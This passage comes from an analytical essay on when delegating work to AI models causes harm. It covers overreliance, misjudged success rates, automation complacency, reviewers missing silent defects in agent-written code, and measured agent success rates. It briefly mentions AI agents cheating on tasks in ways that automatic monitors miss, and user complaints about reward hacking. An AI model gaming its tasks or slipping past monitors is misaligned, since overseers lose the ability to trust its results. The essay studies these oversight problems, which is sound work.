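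These figures do not show that tasks a model can only just do are especially dangerous. Nobody graded the human experts' work for severity, and experts also make disastrous mistakes. GPT-5 won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, but Patwardhan and colleagues give the severity ratings for all task lengths together. Catastrophic results may have been just as common among the short tasks that GPT-5 lost as among the long ones.

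A newer collection of 3,607 user complaints about AI agents has a similar proportion in the most serious category. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* classes 3.4% as severe and 17.1% as significant. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because people choose what to report and a language model assigned the ratings.

### Failures on easy tasks

Models also make some mistakes on easy tasks, not just on those near the limit of their ability. Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which models stopped making errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from simple tests on which models already scored near the maximum. On some tests, faulty questions accounted for about nine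 in ten of the apparent errors, but almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every test. The best models of late 2026 also kept missing a few easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Easy tasks can also become hard without looking any different. *Wrong and More Confident* added irrelevant information to its exam questions. This cannot spoil an answer that was already wrong, so the study also estimated the effect without the tasks that models rarely solved. It concluded that the added information did the most harm on the tasks that the models had rated easiest.

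Whether most failures come from easy or hard tasks depends on how many of each the model is given. A model that succeeds on 99% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones fails 50 times as often on the hard ones, so easy tasks produce more failures in total only if there are over 50 of them for each hard one. Suppose the user catches 70% of the failures on hard tasks, where she expects trouble, and only 5% on easy ones (both rates are invented). Easy tasks then produce more uncaught failures if there are more than about 16 of them for each hard one. Many office jobs probably have at least that much routine work, so most uncaught failures may come from easy tasks, even though each hard task is much riskier.

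There is stronger evidence that failures are harder to see on difficult work. People did not reject more answers as questions got harder, and automatic monitors missed more cheating in complex projects. But both results concern difficulty or complexity, and neither shows that failures are hardest to see when a model has a middling success rate. Failures on easy tasks can be just as hard to see if nobody looks for them.

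There is too little evidence to support the claim that failures do more damage on tasks models can only just do. Testing it would mean grading the severity of failures on tasks with similar stakes but different success rates. GDPval already records how long each task takes a person, so regrading its failures and comparing their severity by task length would be a start.

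## How adopters misjudge what a model can do

The break-even rule assumes the user knows how often the model succeeds and what a success is worth to her. Real adopters have to estimate both, usually from a demonstration, a few attempts of their own, or experience with some other task. If they guess too high, they delegate work that a better-informed person would have kept. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count this as a form of overreliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They think general-purpose language models invite it because their fluency on any topic makes them seem competent at every task.

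### Generalising from a few successes

If the bookkeeper watches her assistant process twenty domestic invoices without an error, she still has to guess how well it will handle foreign ones. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the "human generalization function". It gives how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

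To measure how people generalise from one answer to another, researchers asked them how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including mathematics, law and reasoning puzzles. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers used early responses to find pairs that would, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 examples and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when a belief would change. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, which shows that people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

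Language models often fail where people don't expect them to. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly answered a question about consumer spending, which made people more confident that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also correctly answered a question about three football players swapping positions, then got an almost identical one wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models of late 2026 still have isolated failures of this kind.

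A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one on the work people give it if they overestimate what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. If she concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of problems of all three kinds, it gets a third of them wrong.

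Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well BERT's predicted beliefs matched each model's answers. If b is the predicted belief that the model will be right, a question earns b points when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. A larger α represents a user who minds mistakes more, and that user should delegate only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When this threshold was 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. GPT-4 was still best at 90%, but at 99% Alpaca was best at 0.392 and GPT-4 was worst at 0.379.

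This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. At a threshold of 99%, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. The scores imply that, on questions the models got wrong, people gave both a little over a 60% chance of being right, with GPT-4 only a percentage point or two higher. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, that difference could be due to chance. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, so a model gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The result suggests that people predicted GPT-4's failures no better than Alpaca's, but it does not suggest that GPT-4 would do more harm overall.

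People also carry their expectations of a model from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with help from one simulated assistant. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After every round, people saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right in the next. Each extra 10 points of confidence at the end of one task predicted 3 to 4 extra points at the start of the next task. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence) required.

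These people went wrong by applying what they had learned to a different task and then correcting their judgment slowly. They reacted too little to each result, rather than reading too much into a few successes. Most real users would correct their judgment even more slowly, because nobody shows them the right answer after each attempt.

### Not seeing where the boundary lies

Professionals can misjudge a model even on their own kind of work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the Boston Consulting Group ran in 2023 with 758 of its consultants. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course on prompting it.

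About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do this well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps than those without it and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers roughly 30% higher.

The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the course.

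So GPT-4 must have misled at least 16% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right in the group without the course, and at least 29% in the group with it. The true shares are higher if GPT-4 helped anyone. The course may have made people more willing to rely on GPT-4, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

GPT-4 also made the wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know which brand was right rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for correct ones written without it, so a manager who judged the consultants' work by how well they argued would have preferred the wrong recommendations written with GPT-4.

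GPT-4 is long obsolete, and a current model might well solve the brand task. The researchers also built the trap on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how often consultants meet one in their work. The company decided who got GPT-4, so the experiment measured how much consultants relied on it, not whether they would have chosen it. But they were free to ignore GPT-4, and many evidently did not recognise that they should.

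### Misjudging the gain

An adopter can know a model's success rate and still delegate too much if she overestimates what a success is worth. If a success gains her 100 and a failure loses her 400, unchecked delegation breaks even at a success rate of 80%. If she thinks a success is worth 150, she will start delegating at about 73%, where she loses 35 per task on average.

The best-known evidence of such a mistake comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude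 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). A job that took 71 minutes with AI would have taken about an hour without it, but the programmers believed it would have taken about an hour and a half. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

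The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe because they did each task only once. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some may have kept using it because it made the work easier, which would be reasonable even if it was slower.

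The trial measured lost time, not harm from failures. The projects had strict reviews, and flawed code rarely got through. The trial is relevant to the formula as evidence of how much people delegate, because the programmers were free to work without AI and usually used it anyway.

By the end of 2025 the effect had probably reversed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer).

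Both intervals include zero effect, yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially. It bases that conclusion on what was missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In addition, people who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken.

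These problems probably made the measured gain too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at 6%, or about 20% after a rough correction deliberately biased upwards. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

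METR has since given everyone the same task and varied the model instead. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot showed that the newer model helped more, but it had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped in total.

A 24% saving was therefore a bad prediction for spring 2025 but perhaps a reasonable one for the end of the year. Optimistic adopters may often be early rather than simply wrong, but they are worse off for relying on the models until the models improve.

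People also don't seem to correct their beliefs about the past. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial, which measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

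Some people don't know how much they delegate to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but participants used it on 47%. The study found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort.

A manager who counts only how fast code gets written will overestimate what AI agents are worth, even if the company's programmers don't. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that agents increased coding productivity, but that much of the increase did not reach the finished software. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

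### Selection near the threshold

People can delegate too much even if their estimates are right on average. Suppose a user's estimates of a model's success rate are always off by 10 points, and are too high as often as too low. When she estimates 80%, the true rate is either 70% or 90%. If her work contains twice as many tasks at 70% as at 90%, the average for the tasks she rates at 80% is

(2 × 70% + 90%) / 3 ≈ 76.7%

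With a break-even point of 80%, she expects to lose nothing. But she loses 50 on each task at 70% and gains 50 on each task at 90%, so she loses about 17 per task on average.

The direction of the bias depends on the mix of tasks. If tasks at 90% were twice as common as tasks at 70%, the average would be 83.3% and she would gain 17. When a model has only just become useful for a kind of work, harder tasks probably outnumber easier ones, because it still can't do most of that work. As the model improves, the mix should shift in the user's favour.

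The bias does most damage near the threshold because an error of 10 points can change her decision only there. She will rate a task with a true success rate of 60% at no more than 70%, so she keeps it, and she will rate one with a true rate of 95% at no less than 85%, so she delegates it. A shortfall also does less harm when her estimate is well above the threshold. If the tasks she rates at 90% have an average true rate of 86.7%, she still gains 33 per task instead of the 50 she expected. She could protect herself by delegating only when her estimate is about 83% or more, but she would have to know how success rates are distributed across her tasks to work out that margin.

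Misjudging an AI's success rate by less than 10 percentage points can matter too. Huang and colleagues consider a worker who believes that an AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. In their earlier example, a worker started delegating when the AI's success rate rose from 65% to 70%. If she wrongly believed that it had risen, she would also delegate, and her success rate would fall from 75% to 65%.

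The same kind of selection happens between people. Suppose a third of users overestimate a model by 10 points, a third are right and a third underestimate it by 10 points. They all have a break-even point of 80% and delegate once their estimate reaches it. The last two columns show the average loss from failures per available task, counting tasks that users keep for themselves as zero.

| True success rate | Users who delegate | Their average overestimate | Their net gain per task | Loss from failures, all users | Loss if everyone knew the true rate |
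|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | One third | 10 points | −50 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | Two thirds | 5 points | 0 | 53 | 80 |
| 90% | All | 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Users' estimates of the model's success rate are right on average, but the first adopters all overestimate it. Because of their mistakes, some of the harm happens earlier, when the model does more damage than good. When the success rate reaches 80%, there is less harm than there would be if everyone knew the true rate, because users who underestimate it have not yet adopted the model.

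### Whether early adopters are more overconfident

Early adopters are overconfident in this example because it was set up that way. The evidence on real early adopters is mixed. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested how well people could spot AI-made videos. Those who used AI more, or knew more about it, were better at the task but overestimated themselves more. Older people, who are not usually the first to take up new technology, were also more overconfident. The study also measured overconfidence about spotting AI videos, not about what a model can do.

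Biswas and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI began with higher expectations of its accuracy. In METR's survey, heavier and more experienced users reported larger gains. They may be exaggerating, but people who gain more from AI also have more reason to use it.

In other results, experience did not obviously make people worse judges, but it did not help them much either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), how often people used AI did not predict how well they understood what they wanted from it, but people who felt comfortable with AI understood this better. The consultants' openness to new technology made no clear difference to whether they chose the right brand. In METR's first trial, programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours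 of use.

None of these studies compares people who took up the same tool early with people who took it up late. A proper test would record the success rate each person expected before starting and compare it with the rate they got.

Early adopters would see more failures even if their judgment were no worse than that of later adopters. The central estimate from METR's time horizons is that the success rate on a task of fixed length takes about nine months to rise from 50% to 80%, and another nine to reach 94%. If someone starts when the success rate is 50% and always uses the newest model, about 34% of her attempts will fail in the first nine months. For someone who waits until the rate is 80%, about 12% will fail in the first nine months. The early adopter's attempts fail nearly three times as often, but she may have good reasons to accept this, such as having more to gain or less to lose.

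So early adopters are certainly more exposed, though the case that they are more overconfident rests mainly on the selection argument. Better information about success rates would stop an overconfident adopter from delegating too early, but it would do little to deter one who already knows the risk and accepts it, especially if other people bear part of the loss.

### People who use AI too little

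Many people make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system than others did, and got fewer answers right as a result. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or stop using a system altogether, sometimes because of its past errors. This is consistent with BERT's predictions in the study of generalisation, which were that people would revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer but only 32% of the time after a right one.

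People can lose a lot by underusing a model. Consultants who did the shoe task without GPT-4 produced less and worse work than those who had it. They weren't free to use it, but if they had been and had refused, their own choice would have caused the loss.

Rapid progress probably makes underuse more common. If people revise their beliefs too slowly, someone who found a model useless a year ago may still think models are useless, even though time horizons have since doubled about three times at the recent pace. A bookkeeper at another company may be entering invoices by hand when a current model would process them correctly.

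This weakens the idea that adopters in general expect too much. It weakens the claim about harm less, because one person's caution doesn't undo another's mistake. If half of a company's staff delegate too early and the other half too late, their average estimate of what the model can do may be exactly right. The company still suffers the first group's failures, and it misses the benefit of delegating work that the second group kept.

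## Why people stop checking systems that usually work

Someone who judges a model's success rate correctly can still be harmed by failures she does not notice. The bookkeeper knew from her first weeks of checking that the assistant made mistakes, but by the third month she had stopped looking for them.

Psychologists studied this decline in checking, called automation complacency, in pilots and plant operators long before language models existed. It raises m, the chance that a failure goes uncaught. A better model fails less often, so complacency makes it more harmful only if m rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

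### Experiments with alarms and other aids

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her point as being that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. A graduate student interviewed for the paper about using AI said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

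In laboratory experiments, people with more automation usually do better while it works, and worse when it fails and they have to take over. The drop in performance tends to be largest when the automation chooses what to do instead of presenting information for a person to act on. An AI agent chooses and then acts, so it is the riskier kind of automation.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 articles to estimate how much checking depends on reliability. Participants did two jobs at once, such as steering a cursor while watching for threats, and an imperfect alarm helped with one of them. They could rely on the alarm or look at the evidence themselves. A silent alarm is the closest match to an AI assistant that reports no problems. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the reliability of an alarm's silences, the share that people accepted without checking rose by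 about 9 points. When the alarm sounded, the same increase in reliability raised unchecked acceptance by about 7 points. Direct measures of checking also fell as reliability rose, but only two or three of the articles included them.

People did become complacent, but probably not enough to make a more reliable alarm more dangerous. When the alarm stayed silent, they accepted the silence without checking 60% of the time on average. If that rate is typical of an alarm whose silences are right 80% of the time, making the silences right 81% of the time would raise unchecked acceptance by about 1.5%, from 60% to 60.9%. It would also remove 5% of the errors, so fewer errors would get through overall. More errors could get through only if people had been accepting fewer than about 18% of silences unchecked to begin with. People who use a system for months may relax further than participants in a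 laboratory.

Some of this inattention is also sensible, and "complacency" is a harsh word for it. A person with other work to do should check a reliable system less than an unreliable one. In Schuler's own experiments, participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and they adjusted how often they checked. They accepted some loss of accuracy in spotting threats to give more attention to steering.

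People can also depend too much on poor systems. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but below a reliability of about 75% they may keep using it when they would do better to ignore it. A 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded that an aid is worse than none when its reliability is below about 70%.

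The figure does not transfer easily to AI agents, so it supports the claim that mediocre systems do the most damage less directly than it seems to. Many of these aids answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a threat is present. If both answers are equally likely, guessing is right half the time, so an aid with 70% reliability is only modestly better than guessing, whereas an agent that completes 70% of its software projects is far better than chance. The crossover also depends on how well people do without help, and would be lower for a job they do badly.

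### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known experiment on whether a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In it, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter received either no AI help, recommendations from one of two imperfect AIs, or perfect predictions. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their AI was, let them practise with it, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The results below cover the last 32 applications, and the recruiters' figures are adjusted for differences between the groups.

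| Help given | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect predictions | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs clearly spent much longer on each application than those with the better one. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference is better described as the weaker AI making people work harder than as the better one making them lazy.

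The evidence on decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that gave more credit for confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones, Dell'Acqua found that the group with the weaker AI did better by about 0.2 points, at the edge of statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the difference in effort. He also points out that one group read that its AI was right in the "vast majority" of cases and the other in the "large majority", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages.

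Collins's main objection is that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but using their own judgment lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even recruiters with perfect predictions, who had read that the AI was right more than 99% of the time, overrode it often enough to get about 15% of their decisions wrong. The formula for harm includes only the AI errors that a person misses, but a person who checks can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

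Recruiters followed the better AI's advice 74% of the time and the weaker AI's 53% of the time. Together with the accuracy figures, these rates roughly imply that recruiters accepted about 48% of the better AI's wrong recommendations and only 5% of the weaker AI's. The 5% is hard to believe, because a recruiter who ignored the weaker AI completely would still have agreed with about 28% of its wrong recommendations by making the same mistakes herself. The same arithmetic implies that recruiters rejected 22% of the better AI's correct recommendations and 31% of the weaker AI's. In both groups, these rejections caused more wrong decisions than the accepted errors did.

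Dell'Acqua's theoretical model gives a stronger reason to expect a dip in accuracy with AI of middling quality. In the model, a recruiter gets a payoff of 1 for a right decision, and she can make sure of it through effort that reduces her payoff by C. She makes the effort whenever her chance of being wrong after seeing the AI's signal is greater than C. She is always right if the AI is useless, because she always makes the effort, and if it is perfect, because she doesn't need to. With any AI in between, she sometimes trusts it and is wrong. In a more realistic version, where effort improves her accuracy but doesn't make it perfect, the dip remains, but she is no longer always right with a useless AI.

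The same model limits how deep the dip can be. The recruiter never accepts a chance of error above C on any decision, so if the effort of checking is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a right decision, she will be wrong at most 10% of the time. The dip can be deep only if checking takes a lot of effort compared with what is at stake.

### Missed errors in AI-written code

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch errors in an agent's finished work. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

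Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it in the other 43, so m is about 61%. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the code rather than noticing the problem.

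This agent did not usually work: its first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks. Participants saw two of those failures straight away and still missed most of the silent ones. Evidently, people can miss hard-to-see errors even without a long run of successes to make them complacent. In the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out, participants caught 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. The bookkeeper would get that kind of feedback only when a supplier complained.

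A visible failure may keep people alert only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the two rates support only a guess at the effect of reliability. If they held generally, users would catch about 30% of silent errors when half of an agent's results failed visibly, and about 13% when one in ten did. The share missed would rise from 70% to 87%, a small increase compared with the fivefold fall in visible failures.

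Skill made a larger difference. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. The difference by skill gives some support to Brooker's argument that agents with rare but serious failures are safest with experts, but even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the defects.

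Less is known about how professionals review agents' work on real projects, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research is still lacking. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Those reviewers were not simply approving the AI's code, but the extra rounds may mean only that it had more problems. A volunteer reviewing a stranger's contribution also has reasons for suspicion that a programmer using her own agent may not have.

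Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not help them find the most serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to additional minor problems. The developers found no more of the serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident.

### What a check costs

*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, claims that people approve agents' code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Agents also produce more code to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cites a finding that organisations using an agent from the code editor Cursor merged 26% more changes than those that did not. If total review time stayed the same, reviewers would have about a fifth less time for each change.

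When checking takes as long as doing the work, a user saves no time by delegating and then checking, so she will either do the job herself or skip the check. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and an uncaught failure takes five hours to put right. Suppose also that a check catches every error, and that she redoes failed tasks by hand. With a 15-minute check, delegating and checking is her fastest option on average when the model succeeds between 25% and about 94% of the time. With a 45-minute check, that range shrinks to between 75% and 81%. If the check takes longer than 48 minutes, checking is never the fastest option. She then works by hand if the model succeeds less than 80% of the time, and delegates without checking if it succeeds more often.

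The time a check takes therefore affects how reliable the model is when failures start to go unnoticed. With the 15-minute check, no errors get through until the model is about 94% reliable, and then at most about 6% of tasks fail unnoticed. With the hour-long check, one task in five fails unnoticed as soon as she starts delegating, when the model is still at the edge of its capability. The work in OpenAI's GDPval was closer to the 15-minute case, since a review took about a quarter as long as doing the task. But a review that quick will probably miss some errors.

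A quick check is especially unlikely to catch a language model's errors. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that invented facts appear in a model's output in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, and that its answers tend to match what users already believe. A reader who checks only the parts that sound doubtful may find nothing to check. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people fall back on a model's answer when a task needs more time or thought than they can give it. If so, people will check least on long or difficult work, where checking takes the most effort and models fail more often.

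### Partly automated driving

The most familiar example is cars that steer and brake by themselves while a driver supervises. Google's car project found that its test drivers stopped paying attention. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into a series of crashes, some of them fatal, involving Tesla's Autopilot. Dell'Acqua cites these crashes as an example of drivers handing over too much to the system. Schuler's list of accidents linked to inappropriate use of automation includes a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, and the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty.

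Accidents like these show that inattentive supervision can kill people, but not how often drivers fail to catch a car's mistakes or whether they would have crashed less without the automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' attention as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others did not. Findings also differed on whether partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload or one similar to that of ordinary driving.

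In both automated driving and office work delegated to AI, a person who used to do the job now has to watch for rare errors, which is dull and leaves her out of practice. A bookkeeper who glances at the total before approving a batch of payments has much the same role as a driver who glances up from a phone.

In other ways the two are very different. A driver may have only a second or two to react, so she has to be watching when the car goes wrong. The bookkeeper doesn't have to watch constantly. As long as she checks before the money leaves, she can review payments an hour later, check a random sample, or ask a colleague to look at the large ones. But a car's errors are much easier to see than a wrong account number.

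That difference in visibility makes driving an unusually favourable case for the claim. An alert driver catches nearly every serious error, so m starts close to zero and can rise many times over. Arbital's example works only if the driver's chance of missing an error rises more than a hundredfold, which is possible if the driver of the less reliable car misses one error in a thousand. A rise that large is impossible for programmers who already miss 61% of silent defects, because m cannot go above 100%.

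Driverless taxis have no driver responsible for catching the car's errors from moment to moment, so a driver's complacency cannot make them less safe. Their safety depends on how often and how badly the car fails. A driverless service that is safer than human drivers would confirm the part of John D. Cook's account in which danger falls again once a technology is good enough. It would not show how dangerous it is for the public to supervise a less reliable car, because a company can skip that stage by testing with trained staff instead.

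### Where people notice failures least

If people check a system less as it improves, they will be most likely to miss its failures when it almost never fails. OpenAI warned in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that overreliance would probably grow as models became more capable. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that repeated good results widen the gap, while severe failures may be too rare to close it. They offer a framework and no new data, but their reasoning fits what Schuler found with alarms.

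This suggests that people are more watchful when a model can only just do a task than when it does the task reliably, because the failures they find out about remind them to check. A failure on a task that the model has completed a thousand times is much more likely to take them by surprise. On m alone, the riskiest tasks are those well within the model's ability.

The number of uncaught failures depends on how many failures occur as well as the share that people miss. Suppose users of a coding agent miss 61% of its silent errors, as Dissanayake's participants did, and a better agent would make them stop checking altogether. They would then miss every error, about 1.6 times the original share. To keep the number of uncaught errors the same, the agent would have to fail only about 39% less often, for example by improving from a 90% success rate to about 94%. Anthropic's test with dangerous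 commands also suggests that a small improvement could be enough, since the share that testers let through rose only from about 83% to about 95% over a session.

So complacency by itself can increase the number of uncaught failures only if people start out catching most errors and their attention then falls sharply over a small improvement in reliability. The first condition is true of an alert driver and may be true of someone who reads every line of a short contract. The second was true of the user in the earlier example, who stopped checking at about 93% reliability. A company that drops its review process once a model passes some target could cause a similar drop in checking for all its staff at once.

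Lower attention may also make each uncaught failure do more harm. If nobody checks the supplier list, a wrong account number can stay in it for months and affect every payment in that time. And if Bainbridge was right, the people who find the error will be out of practice at the work needed to repair it. Experiments that last an hour or two cannot measure either effect. Both would grow with reliability, and neither is capped at 100%, as m is.

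## How often agents succeed at the work people give them

How much harm inattention does depends on how reliable models are at the work people give them. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, unless somebody stepped in to help. OpenAI's researchers delegated those tasks anyway, and their use of agents is growing fast.

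### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, covers the company's whole research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to determine how each task in past sessions ended. It grouped tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need and dropped those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

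OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) uses an updated method and covers how often agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates, and the last column is derived from them.

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March | Success without help, October | Growth in the odds of success |
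|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

Many of the tasks that agents could not finish alone still got done with help. If 13% of the longer tasks succeeded without help in March, and more than half of all successes needed help, then at least 26% of the longer tasks succeeded overall. This is a rough minimum because the two posts used different methods.

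Delegating work to agents can make sense even when they fail this often. Suppose a success is worth $100 to a researcher and she catches every failure before it does any harm. At a 35% success rate, she gains as long as writing the instructions and checking the result take less than $35 worth of her time. If she doesn't check, she gains only if a failure costs her less than about $54. Much research code probably meets that condition, since a failed experiment usually wastes some computing time and little else.

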